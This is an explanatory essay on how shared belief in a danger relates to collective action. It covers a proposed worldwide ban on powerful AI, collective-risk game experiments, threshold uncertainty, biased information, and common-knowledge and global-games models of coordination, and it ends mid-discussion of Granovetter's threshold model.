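# Shared belief in a threat, joint action against it, and the opposition that weakens both

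## The argument that agreement on a danger must come before joint action

Some dangers shrink only if many people, firms and governments each give something up. Examples include epidemics, overfishing and climate change, and some researchers add very powerful artificial intelligence. Such dangers usually create a collective action problem, in which all gain if all contribute, but each gains more by leaving the sacrifice to others. Ten fishing crews who share a bay would all do better if they all caught less, but any one crew does best by fishing hard while the other nine hold back.

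Many writers on these problems think people will not make sacrifices together unless they broadly agree that the danger is real. They often add that measures requiring sacrifice leave some people worse off, and that those people have reason to break up the agreement.

Much of the recent debate concerns existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining this as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A nuclear war that darkened the sky for years and starved the whole world would be an example. The definition also covers outcomes that leave people alive, such as a collapse from which society never recovers.

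### A worldwide ban on very powerful AI

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the clearest recent form of the argument. They describe four ways humanity might survive if AI systems were on course to become powerful enough to destroy it. Scientific barriers could keep such systems from ever existing. Humanity could ban the research, which they call a "cultural plateau" because AI's capability would level off by human choice. The systems could have goals that give them no reason to destroy anyone, or people could reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

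The ban they have in mind would have to last for thousands of years, so it must be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody able to overturn it has a reason to. A ban might permit today's systems and forbid anything stronger, but the line would be fuzzy. More radical versions would outlaw machine learning altogether, or even programming languages. Governments could enforce a ban by treaty, as they do with chemical weapons, or by controlling the scarce chips that large models need. A taboo like the one against human cloning might partly take the place of these measures.

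Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles, one of which is that the world does not agree that AI is an existential threat. They quote an earlier interview with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who said that industries complied with the state in the world wars because they understood there was an emergency. He said of AI, "We don't have clear and present danger." The three philosophers write that without agreement on the danger, it is hard to see why humanity would ban the technology.

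Another obstacle is temptation, because AI has lucrative uses and engineers like making systems more powerful. As people build AI into their work and public life, they may also pass "points of no return", after which giving it up becomes harder and harder.

The remaining obstacle is the race between developers, which would continue even if everyone agreed on the danger. The winner collects vast rewards while everyone bears the risk, and if one developer stops, its rivals carry on.

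Suppose ten laboratories can each build a system worth 5 to its builder, and each system adds an expected harm of 20, split evenly among the ten. A laboratory that builds gains 5 and adds only 2 to its own expected losses, so it is better off building regardless of what the others do. But if all ten build, each gains 5 and suffers an expected harm of 20, which leaves it 15 worse off than if nobody had built. This can happen even if all ten know these figures.

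Let H be the harm that a laboratory thinks each system does. The laboratory will stop on its own only if its share of the harm it adds, H/10, is more than 5, which means an H above 50. A binding ban on all ten laboratories would also cost it 5 but would spare it ten shares of H/10, which is H, so it will support the ban if H is above 5. Laboratories that put H between 5 and 50 would vote for the ban but keep building until it came, and those that put H below 5 would vote against it. A stronger belief in the harm can therefore turn a laboratory from an opponent of the ban into a supporter without changing what it does in the meantime.

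Cappelen and colleagues set similar conditions for any ban. The relevant decision-makers must become convinced that AI is extremely dangerous, judge that the danger outweighs the benefits, and be able to coordinate well enough to overcome the collective action problem. Cappelen and colleagues describe three ways these conditions could be met: reflection and public debate, with the abolition of chattel slavery as a possible precedent; persuasion by future AI systems themselves; and accidents that shock people into agreement.

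How much experts agree about the danger of AI depends on what they are asked. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, found that 77 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned with catastrophic risks. This is a mild statement, which a person can accept while opposing any ban. Opinion divides more when surveys ask for probabilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey that asked researchers from leading AI conferences about AI able to outperform people at every task. About 38 per cent gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and presumably most of the rest gave a lower chance.

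Such disagreement need not be permanent. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which urges a major machine-learning conference to build that consensus, concedes that AI scientists disagree immensely. But it argues that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before they built a consensus through sustained effort in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. It adds that people who cannot agree on the size of a risk may still agree on how to measure it. The climate case shows that scientists can reach agreement, but not whether governments will then act on it.

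Agreement on probabilities might not be enough for joint action, even among decision-makers. Kate Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the three philosophers' paper, raises a problem about the scope of a decision. The precautionary principle tells a decision-maker, roughly, to avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. Suppose there are a thousand separate decisions to release a slightly stronger AI system, and each adds one chance in ten thousand of catastrophe. A minister who judges them one at a time will approve every one, since each brings real benefits at a tiny risk. Another minister who accepts the same probabilities but judges the whole series sees a risk of nearly one in ten and may forbid it. Vredenburgh thinks politicians will probably choose the narrow view, citing their short-term thinking about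 climate change.

In their published reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a point about politics. They maintain that an ideal decision-maker would still choose a ban at some stage, partly because they would take into account that each year of development makes the next year's harder to stop. This seems right, but only for the ideal case. For real governments, agreement on the danger has to include some agreement on which decisions they are judging together.

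### How discussion of a risk can fail

Part of this argument dates back to June 2020, when few technical researchers wrote about extinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) lists social conditions that would make an AI catastrophe more likely. One of these, called discourse impairment, is that people and institutions fail to assess and address the risk together because they have trouble communicating about it.

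Politicisation is one of the causes they name. Arguments for or against existential safety could become tightly linked with political ideologies, which could lower the quality of discussion. Beliefs about climate change already correlate strongly with party affiliation. They note that Seth Baum raised the same possibility in 2018 in his work on politicised scepticism, which is doubt that people express publicly for purposes other than understanding the issue.

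The other causes Critch and Krueger give can arise without political conflict. Too many false alarms could lead the public to ignore warnings. Researchers could keep quiet because they fear spreading dangerous knowledge or because the subject sounds like science fiction. These causes can reinforce one another. Critch and Krueger cite an argument that climate scientists may systematically understate their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. If so, the public hears a milder message than the experts believe, and agreement forms around an estimate that is too low.

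Critch and Krueger present all this as a possibility and do not measure it. Their claim is also weaker than the three philosophers' claim. In their account, bad discussion makes collective decisions worse, but they never say that a ban requires shared belief. They list unsafe development races as a separate hazard, in which competing teams may cut back on safety even when each team understands the danger.

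Discussion can decay on its own, but people can also damage it deliberately. Three related terms need defining. Propaganda is organised messaging meant to move opinion, whether its content is true, selective or false. A wartime poster that urges households to save bread is propaganda even if it is entirely accurate. Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads to mislead people, as when a manufacturer advertises its paint as harmless while knowing it is poisonous. Misinformation is false or misleading information spread without that intent, as when a shopkeeper trusts the advertisement and repeats it to customers.

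Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat damage to public information as an existential risk factor, meaning something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or a response harder, whether or not it is an existential risk itself. They propose that social media recommendation systems increase polarisation, that polarised voters elect politicians who refuse to compromise, and that parliaments then struggle to pass laws against pressing dangers. On climate change, they state that the public and politicians must be able to agree on the dangers and on the strategies against them. Their position paper presents these causal paths as a hypothesis, so it is better evidence that researchers hold this view than that the view is correct.

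### The reasoning link by link

Put together, the full argument has five links. Some are claims of logic and some are claims of fact, and several mix the two.

1. Belief in a danger makes people willing to pay to reduce it. This is a claim of fact. Nobody contradicts herself by believing in a danger and refusing to pay, since she may think the remedy useless or expect to be dead before the harm arrives.
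2. Enough of the actors whose cooperation the measure needs must hold the belief. It is a matter of logic that a measure fails if someone it cannot do without refuses to take part. Who those actors are is a matter of fact. For a halt to the most advanced AI, Scher and colleagues name the United States and China. They estimate that an American pause alone might buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two without worldwide enforcement would probably buy a couple of years.
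3. Each actor must expect the others to act. This follows logically if the payoffs resemble those of the ten laboratories, where a party that stops alone gives up its gain and still suffers nearly all the harm. Whether a real danger has such payoffs is a question of fact. Some theorists ask for more, namely common knowledge, where everyone knows that the others share the belief, knows that they know it, and so on.
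4. Measures that cost a lot create opponents. This is a claim of fact, and it depends on who pays. Scher and colleagues admit that their own treaty would give up useful AI, cede America's technological lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets, which amounts to a fair list of likely opponents. A cost spread thinly over millions of people might rouse nobody.
5. Opponents gain by attacking the belief. If support for a measure rests on belief in the danger, it follows that anyone who weakens the belief weakens the measure. The motive is therefore a matter of logic. Whether opponents act on it, and whether they succeed, is a matter of fact. They could also leave the belief alone and attack the remedy as ruinous or pointless.

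Cappelen and colleagues defend the earlier part of this chain, up to coordination. Organised opposition turns the chain into a loop, because the burden of the measure gives people a reason to destroy the belief that made it possible. The argument for this loop depends on factual claims that reasoning about incentives cannot settle.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

People who say that agreement "must come first" may mean that shared belief is necessary, so that joint action never happens without it. Others may mean that it is sufficient, so that action follows once people agree, or only that it helps.

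Almost nobody in this literature argues that agreement on a danger is enough to produce joint action. The race obstacle rules that out, and the leaders of AI companies seem to be counterexamples, since they warn about AI while building it. Scher and colleagues collect their statements. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has called AI a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation. The case of the ten laboratories shows that they could believe these warnings and still build AI, though a sceptic may doubt their sincerity.

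The claim that agreement is necessary is more contested, even within the paper that relies on it. In one of the routes to a ban that Cappelen and colleagues describe, rulers see that stronger AI would upset an order that favours them, and ban it to protect their own authority. These rulers need to believe that AI threatens their position, but not that it threatens humanity, which is in tension with the paper's condition that decision-makers be convinced of extreme danger. Scher and colleagues say explicitly that others may support a halt without any concern about AI escaping human control, because a halt would also guard against mass unemployment and misuse. They would offer reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure, and use sanctions if needed. In the example of the ten laboratories, a disbeliever who loses 5 under a ban will accept it for a payment of 6.

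Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) go further in *Automation and its Discontents*, where they expect that anger over rapid job losses could unite workers across borders behind a freeze on AI, which would protect against existential risk "incidentally". If they are right, casting doubt on the risk of human extinction would do very little to weaken the coalition, because it would not depend on belief in that risk. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they know of no good example of a field in which labour unrest brought a permanent ban on automation, though New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under a law inspired by worries about job losses. They also doubt that unrest would spread, because discontented American workers have little influence on Chinese policy and a country that kept building AI could expect faster growth. Their reply makes a worldwide ban without shared belief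 in the danger look unlikely, but it is a much weaker argument against a national ban or a less demanding measure.

The claim that belief merely helps joint action is the easiest to defend, but it is not trivially true. Someone who becomes convinced that AI will be very powerful sees the potential gains as well as the danger, and if he also expects others to build it anyway, he may decide to join them. Scher and colleagues report that Musk has given this expectation as his reason for taking part in the race.

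## How belief in a danger becomes willingness to pay to prevent it

The first link in the argument is that people who believe in a danger will pay to reduce it. Someone who weighs only her own expected gains should pay a cost c if p × L × d is greater than c. Here p is the probability, as she sees it, that the loss will occur if the protective effort fails, L is the size of the loss to her, and d is the amount by which her payment raises the chance that the effort succeeds.

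Persuasion can raise p, the believed probability of the loss, and sometimes L, its size. In a large group the obstacle is usually d, the chance that one payment decides the outcome. Suppose a town of 10,000 households will get a flood wall if at least 5,000 of them pay €100 each. One household's payment matters only if exactly 4,999 of the others pay. If each of the others is as likely to pay as not, which is about the most favourable case, the chance of this is roughly 0.8 per cent. A household that is certain to lose €10,000 without the wall gains only about €80, on average, by paying €100. On a street of ten households that needs five payers, the chance that one payment is decisive is about 25 per cent under the same assumption, and the payment is worth nearly €2,500. Going from the street to the town divides the value of paying by about thirty, and stronger belief can't always make up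 for that, because p cannot exceed 1.

*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to groups of eight. Each player can give a tenth of her money, and if too few give, there is a risk that all of them lose everything. In one version nobody knows how many contributors the group needs, and every number from zero to eight is equally likely. One player's contribution is then decisive one time in nine, so giving pays only if she believes the risk is above 0.9. This threshold rises with the size of the group. With ten players it would be 1.1, so even a player certain that a shortfall would mean losing everything would do better to keep her money.

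In the earlier example of ten laboratories, d is one tenth, because a laboratory that stops alone removes a tenth of the harm. This is far larger than d in the flooded town, which is one reason to expect more from talks among a few powerful parties than from appeals to millions of people.

### A danger that everyone in the room believes in

People are often more generous than this formula suggests, so it needs testing. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) gave each of six players €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account after seeing what the others had given in the previous round. If the account reached €120 by the end, the players kept their remaining money. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, which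 they knew from the start. They never got their contributions back.

Five of the ten groups that faced a 90 per cent risk reached the target. Only one in ten did so at 50 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent. Since everyone in a group knew the same figure, the comparison shows the effect of a stronger belief when agreement is complete. The effect was large, but half the groups at 90 per cent still failed, even though an equal split would have left each player with €20 for certain, while a player who gave nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep €4. A later mathematical model of the game, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, notes that most groups missed the target by a small margin. This is the worst way to fail, because the players have given up nearly enough money to be safe and still risk losing the rest.

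The failures at 10 per cent are less puzzling. A player who gives nothing and lets the group fail can expect to keep €36, so someone who cares only about money should prefer failure to everyone paying €20 for success.

The same arithmetic shows how sure players must be before they should pay. Suppose k of the six split the €120 equally and the rest give nothing. Each payer keeps 40 − 120/k for certain. If the payers give nothing instead, each can expect to keep 40 × (1 − p). Paying is better when 40 − 120/k > 40 × (1 − p), which simplifies to p > 3/k.

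| Players who pay | Each pays | Each keeps | Believed risk must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | €20 | €20 | 0.5 |
| 5 | €24 | €16 | 0.6 |
| 4 | €30 | €10 | 0.75 |
| 3 | €40 | €0 | 1 (never worth paying) |

This assumes that the players are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average winnings. People who dislike gambling would pay even if their belief in the danger were somewhat weaker. It also assumes that the group fails if the payers withdraw. If others would cover for a missing payer, each player is tempted not to pay, however much she fears the loss.

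A few doubters therefore raise the conviction needed from everyone else, and the effect can cascade. Imagine six players who put the risk at 0.95, 0.8, 0.7, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.3. Their average is about 0.66, comfortably above the 0.5 that a six-way split requires. The player at 0.3 won't join, so the other five each need a belief above 0.6, and the player at 0.55 drops out. The remaining four need a belief above 0.75, which two of them lack. The last two have only €80 between them and cannot reach the target. (This supposes that the players know what the others believe; guessing wrongly can sink a group whose members are all convinced.)

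The equal split causes much of the damage here. A player who puts the risk at p should be willing to give up to €40 × p to save the group, so these six would together give as much as €158. If each player paid in proportion to their belief in the risk, an average belief above 0.5 would be enough to save the group, and one sceptic would do little harm. But people could then pay less by professing doubt.

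Players also hold back for strategic reasons unrelated to doubt. The Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* describes a newer ten-round game, again for groups of six, in which even repeated losses did not reliably strengthen cooperation. It attributes the groups' reduced contributions to strategic restraint.

When a group must reach a fixed target, small differences in willingness to contribute can decide whether it succeeds. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* reports a long-running game in which players had to give 50 units each, on average, to reach the target. Before COVID-19, they gave nearly 51 when the risk of loss was 90 per cent and a little over 48 when it was 60 per cent. That difference of only about 5 per cent was enough to leave the average group short at the lower risk.

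*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups in an experimental game did better when players could tell each other how they felt and how they expected the game to go. The messages helped public-spirited players to keep paying when the group had fallen behind, but did not change how genuine free riders behaved. This supports the view that some people will not pay however clearly they see the risk. The paper suggests from the same result that climate negotiations may achieve more by drawing on existing goodwill than by persuading sceptics. This seems too quick, because a free rider in a game may fully understand the danger and simply prefer that others pay, while a sceptic about climate change disputes the danger itself.

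### Uncertainty about where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to raise, but with most real dangers nobody knows how much is enough. In a 2012 experiment, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain about the threshold at which a disaster would strike, while uncertainty about how much damage it would do made no difference.

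In a second experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*) looked for the amount of uncertainty at which this happens. They divided 500 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. For some groups the threshold was exactly 150 chips. Other groups knew only a range centred on 150, from which a computer drew the threshold after the students had chosen.

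The expected-loss rule predicts when cooperation should break down. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the group is on course to buy 150 chips, a student who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could fall anywhere in a range W chips wide, one chip changes the chance of disaster by only 1/W. An expensive chip then earns its buyer 15/W euros in added safety, plus the €0.05, so it repays its €1 price only if W is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8. The chip returns €1.55 if the range is ten chips wide but only €0.80 if it is twenty, in which case a selfish student would not buy it.

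The students behaved much as predicted:

| Threshold | Groups of ten that certainly avoided disaster | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 treatment still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping disaster. Beyond the dividing line, the largest reduction any group achieved in the probability of disaster was 7 per cent, in the widest range. The students there gave much too little, though more than the theory predicts for selfish players, who would give nothing.

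These failures show that shared belief in a danger is not sufficient for joint action. All the students knew that the threshold existed, what missing it would cost them and how likely each value was. In the 140 to 160 treatment, all ten groups failed, even though each student would have gone home with €32 if everyone in the group had bought sixteen chips, compared with €16 if nobody had bought any.

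The result also explains why uncertainty about the damage is less harmful. If the loss is equally likely to be €10 or €20, its average is still €15, and a student who knows the threshold still knows that the last chip determines whether the group avoids the loss. Among people who accept that a danger is real, not knowing how bad it would be apparently weakens cooperation much less than not knowing how far they can safely go.

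Fernández Domingos and colleagues list disruptive technologies such as AI alongside climate change and pandemics as dilemmas of this type. If AI becomes catastrophically dangerous beyond some level of capability, nobody can yet say where that level is. This would put a worldwide limit on AI on the unfavourable side of Barrett and Dannenberg's line. They conclude that where fear of the threshold fails as a deterrent, enforcement has to replace it. They give the example of the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

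Better science might narrow the range, but it may come after cooperation has broken down. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether narrowing it partway through still helps. They used a version of Milinski's game in which a group that missed the target lost 90 per cent of its remaining money for certain. Some groups began knowing only that the target lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. The wider of these two ranges did not help, but the narrower one raised cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably.

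Free-riding remained profitable even with the narrow warning. A player who has given $22, her equal share of the highest possible target, has $18 left and would lose about $16 of it if disaster strikes. Her last dollar lowers the chance of disaster by about one in 24, so it saves her about 67 cents on average. Cooperation rose anyway, which suggests that players respond to clearer danger more than self-interest requires.

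These players could calculate the odds. When people do not know the probabilities, some studies find that groups do worse, while others find no significant effect, according to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*. Uncertainty can also bias people towards comforting beliefs. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) describes earlier experiments in which people who were less sure of the size of a shared resource were more likely to overestimate it and take too much, perhaps out of optimism.

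### What biased and false information does to contributions

In all these games the researchers gave everyone accurate information. Innocenti and Rohde (2025), in *Selective exposure reduces voluntary contributions*, instead let people choose their information. They ran an online experiment with a large sample of the German public, in which groups of four could pay into a joint project. The project's returns were either high enough for the group to gain from paying or too low. Some participants could first consult one of two free sources, one more likely to report low returns and the other high.

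Eighty-seven per cent of those offered the choice took it, and 65 per cent of these picked the source that leaned towards low returns. Their confidence in the project fell on average. They also contributed less than people who received no information, and more of them gave nothing.

Selfish people were more likely than others to pick the source that usually reported high returns, so they do not seem to have been looking for an excuse. Each source occasionally proved the opposite of its usual message beyond doubt, so only the source that usually reported low returns could prove that returns were high. Innocenti and Rohde suggest that public-spirited people may have gone to it hoping for that proof, and mostly came away with inconclusive bad news.

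This game had no threshold and no disaster, so it is better evidence about belief in a remedy than about belief in a danger. A purely selfish player would give nothing whatever the returns, so a change in beliefs could lower contributions only because some participants cared about the others or wanted to do what was right. Belief in a danger may likewise work mainly by leading people with these motives to act on them.

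Fernández Domingos and colleagues study outright false information using simulated players, who copy whichever strategies earn more. Some players pay to learn how many contributors the group needs, and others rely on what they hear from their neighbours. Random errors in the messages did little harm, but sources that always claimed the group needed no contributors made groups fail more often. These sources did up to three times as much damage in well-connected positions as in random ones. The damage faded once the sources were gone. Players who paid for accurate information also limited the damage by passing it on to their neighbours.

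Few players may pay to learn the threshold. In this model, knowing it is never worth more to a player than the cost of contributing, since she could contribute just to be safe and waste at most that amount. If neighbours share what they learn, she does even better by letting someone else find out. Finding out whether a danger is real thus becomes a second collective action problem inside the first. It is an open question how far this applies to people, especially when someone is creating the uncertainty deliberately.

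### From players to governments

Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026), in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, reviewed 165 studies and found that threshold games fit treaty negotiations fairly well. The games fit individuals' everyday choices less well, because few people think about a collective target when they drive to work or eat meat.

The review also gives reasons for caution. Of the 165 studies, 92 used only students, and just 21 recruited from groups with a particular stake, such as climate policy-makers. Most games start with no history of cooperation or conflict, and few let players talk. Players nearly always cooperate by handing over money, while real cooperation often means refraining from something profitable. Two of the studies compared what people gave in a game with what they gave to buy carbon credits, and found that giving in the game may not predict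 giving for the credits well.

Some of these differences might make governments more cooperative than students. Governments negotiate for years, can punish one another through trade and can write conditions into treaties. Other differences might make them less cooperative. A student decides for herself and pays with money she received an hour earlier, whereas a minister decides for firms and voters who will bear the cost and may fight the decision. The students also had no reason to doubt the odds they heard, because the researchers who announced the odds ran the draw themselves. No government can find out the odds of an AI catastrophe in this way. The games therefore show what people do once they accept a probability, but they provide little evidence about how rival states would come to accept the same one.

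## Why people must also know that others share the belief

Even if two rival governments accept the same estimate of a danger, each may hold back because it doubts that the other accepts it. The third link in the argument is that a party acts only if it expects the others to act, and it has to base that expectation partly on a guess about what they believe.

### When acting pays only in company

In most of the games so far, a player could gain by letting others contribute. Some kinds of cooperation lack this temptation. *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes altruistic cooperation, where people give something up to benefit others, from mutualistic cooperation, where they benefit themselves and others at once. Drivers who all keep to the left cooperate mutualistically, and none of them would gain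 by switching sides.

In a simple game of this kind, a person who acts gives up c and receives b only if enough others act too. If q is the chance that enough others will act, acting brings q × b − c on average, so it is worthwhile only if q > c/b.

Suppose meeting a new safety standard costs a firm €2 million. If at least half the industry meets it, large customers will insist on it, and each firm that complies will earn an extra €5 million. A firm should therefore adopt the standard if it puts the chance that at least half will comply above 0.4. If all the firms expect the others to adopt it, they all will, and each will gain €3 million after costs. If they all expect the others to refuse, none will adopt it. Either expectation would prove correct, and the firms could hold the same view of the danger in both cases.

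Games with a known threshold also contain a coordination problem. Barrett and Dannenberg's students had good reason to buy the last few chips their group needed, but only if they expected the others to buy the rest.

The same difficulty can block a ban that most parties want. Suppose six of the ten laboratories in the earlier example would vote for a binding ban, but any laboratory that calls for it without the others will anger its investors. All six may stay quiet, and each may then mistake the others' silence for opposition.

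### The two generals

A private belief is what a person thinks about a matter, and a second-order belief is what she thinks other people believe about it. If twenty villagers each notice a crack in a dam while walking alone, they all have the same private belief, but none knows that the others have it. If a surveyor then points out the crack at a village meeting, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone there knows about it, knows that the others know, and so on.

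An old puzzle shows how hard it is to build common knowledge from private messages. Two generals camp on opposite hills and can defeat the enemy in the valley only if they attack together. The first sends a messenger to propose an attack at dawn, but the enemy may capture him, so the first general wants confirmation. The second general sends one, but he doesn't know whether it arrived. However many messengers get through, the general who sent the last one can't be sure that he arrived.

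In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) turned this puzzle into a game with probabilities. In the economist Strzalecki's version, the enemy may be strong or weak, and only the first general learns which. If the enemy is weak, the generals' computers automatically exchange messages and confirmations until one gets lost.

Suppose the enemy has a 51 per cent chance of being strong and a 49 per cent chance of being weak, the same probabilities that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives its two situations. Suppose also that one message in a hundred is lost, that attacking always lowers a general's payoff by 4, and that a joint attack on a weak enemy raises it by 6. He should then attack only if he is more than two-thirds sure that the other general will too.

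1. If the enemy is strong, the first general stays put.
2. If the second general has received no message, the enemy is almost certainly strong (about 99 per cent), so he stays put too.
3. Now suppose the first general knows that the enemy is weak but has received no confirmation. Either his message went missing or the confirmation did. The first is slightly more likely, because a confirmation can go missing only if the message got through. So there is a little over a 50 per cent chance that the second general has heard nothing and will stay put. The first general is less than two-thirds sure of company, and stays put.
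4. If the second general has received the message but no reply to his confirmation, it is again slightly more likely than not that his confirmation went missing. In that case the first general is waiting, as in step 3, and will not attack. The second general therefore stays put as well.
5. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages.

The generals never attack, even if a hundred messages have arrived and both have long known that the enemy is weak. Rubinstein concludes that having a large but finite number of layers of "he knows that I know" can be very different from having common knowledge. *Faulty Communication* finds that this failure also occurs with more realistic timing and can also affect larger groups who meet publicly but never all together. Diplomats therefore have a reason to hold a full session even when they have already settled everything in smaller meetings.

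The conclusion depends on the stakes. If a joint attack brought each general 10 instead of 6, he would need to be only 40 per cent sure that the other would join him, so the chance in step 3, just under a half, would be enough. Both generals could then attack as soon as the first message arrived.

### Public events and loudspeakers

The political scientist Michael Chwe applied this reasoning to public ceremonies in *Rational Ritual* (2001). A royal procession shows each onlooker the king's power and lets her see that the rest of the crowd is watching too. The king could send the same information to every household by letter, but nobody would know who else had read it. Chwe uses this to explain why people at many gatherings sit in a circle facing inwards, where they can see one another paying attention. It also explains why a company whose product is useful only if many others buy it, such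 as a new type of computer, may pay extra to advertise during the most-watched football match of the year. Each viewer knows that many others are seeing the advertisement.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, which draws on the work of the psychologist Steven Pinker, suggests that people mostly experience common knowledge as an intuition that a fact is "out there", rather than by working through endless layers of who knows what. In the simplest cases, they can all see that everyone is watching the same thing happen. Even an accident on live television could create this intuition.

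In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) tested whether people treat common knowledge differently from other knowledge. Participants decided whether to attempt a risky form of cooperation with a partner. In one condition, each partner learned the payoffs separately. In another, a messenger informed them both, and in a third, a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both at once. More people attempted to cooperate after the loudspeaker announcement than in either other condition.

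The messenger worked less well than the loudspeaker, which we would not expect if people cared only about whether their partner had the facts. This is good evidence that people distinguish common knowledge from knowledge they merely share. But the experiment tested pairs, which are the easiest case because each person has to guess what only one other person is thinking.

### How much confidence is enough

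Governments sign treaties and firms form cartels without common knowledge in the strict sense, so joint action can't require it. In 1989 Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed that strong enough belief can take the place of knowledge. Everyone must believe the fact with probability at least p, believe with probability at least p that everyone else does too, and so on. People can then act together if p is high enough compared with c/b.

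Suppose ten ministers attend a briefing about a danger, and each has a 95 per cent chance of paying attention. A minister who listened can't be sure that anyone else did, so the briefing doesn't create common knowledge. But she can be about 99 per cent sure that at least seven of the other nine listened, and every other minister who listened can reason the same way. If acting is worthwhile when at least seven others join in, and every minister who listened plans to act, each of them has reason to go ahead unless the drawbacks of acting are nearly as large as the benefit.

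This also clarifies the generals' problem. They may have a hundred layers of knowledge, but the one waiting for a reply can be only about half sure that his last message arrived. The ministers don't have even one complete layer, because some may have missed the news, but those who heard it can be nearly certain that most of the others did too.

Institutions can reduce how confident each party must be that others will act. The Paris Agreement on climate change did not take effect until at least 55 countries, producing at least 55 per cent of emissions, had joined. A clause like this removes most of the risk of acting alone, though governments that sign are still tempted to let others do most of the work afterwards.

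The third link therefore holds in a weaker form. Parties need some confidence that enough others will act, and how much they need depends on what they would lose by acting alone.

### When everyone's estimate is slightly different

Even small differences in how people see a danger can determine whether they act. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, study games in which each player receives a slightly inaccurate private signal about the situation. If each player gains more from acting when others act, such games often have only one possible outcome, even when two would be possible if players had exact information.

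Consider two governments that could each adopt a costly measure. If both adopt it, each gains s, which is larger when the danger is more serious. A government that adopts it alone gets s − 10. If s is above 10, each should adopt it whatever the other does, and if s is below 0, neither should. If s is between 0 and 10 and both know it exactly, they may both adopt the measure or both hold back, depending on what they expect of each other.

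Now suppose each government has its own estimate of s, with a small error, and thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own. Gilli (2022) reviews the basic logic of such cases in *Notes on Global Games*.

1. A government whose estimate is below 0 holds back.
2. A government whose estimate is barely above 0 thinks there is about an even chance that the other's estimate is below 0, in which case the other will hold back. Acting would gain it almost nothing with company and lose it almost 10 without, which is a loss of about 5 on average. So it holds back too.
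3. The same argument now applies to a government with a slightly higher estimate, and then to the next. A government with an estimate of k can expect at most k − 5 from acting, so the argument continues until k reaches 5.
4. A similar argument runs down from the top. A government whose estimate is above 10 acts regardless. One whose estimate is just below 10 has at least an even chance of company, which is enough to make acting worthwhile, and so on down to 5.

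Each government therefore acts if its estimate is above 5 and holds back if it is below. If s is 3, both would gain by acting together and both can see this, but neither acts. If s is 7, both act, whereas two governments that knew s exactly might not have. This happens even when the errors are tiny, so a small drop in both estimates, from just above 5 to just below it, stops all action.

The method also shows why large coalitions are difficult to form. As the errors become negligible, a player at the dividing line treats every level of participation by the others as equally likely. If a measure needs a share m of all the players, the chance that enough will join is 1 − m, so she acts only if 1 − m > c/b. A measure that needs half the players can therefore go ahead if what each gives up by joining is less than half of what she would gain from success, but if it needs nine-tenths of them, the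 limit falls to a tenth.

All this assumes that the players rely mainly on their own estimates. If they trust the same public assessment, their situation is nearly the same as when both know s, and the outcome again depends on what they expect of each other. A trusted assessment thus makes it possible to act on less serious dangers, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

### Cascades and hidden opinions

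People can often wait to see what others do instead of guessing. The sociologist Granovetter (1978) built a model of riots on this. A person's threshold is the proportion of the group he would have to see join before he did. "Instigators" have a threshold of zero, while cautious people may have one of 80 or 90 per cent.

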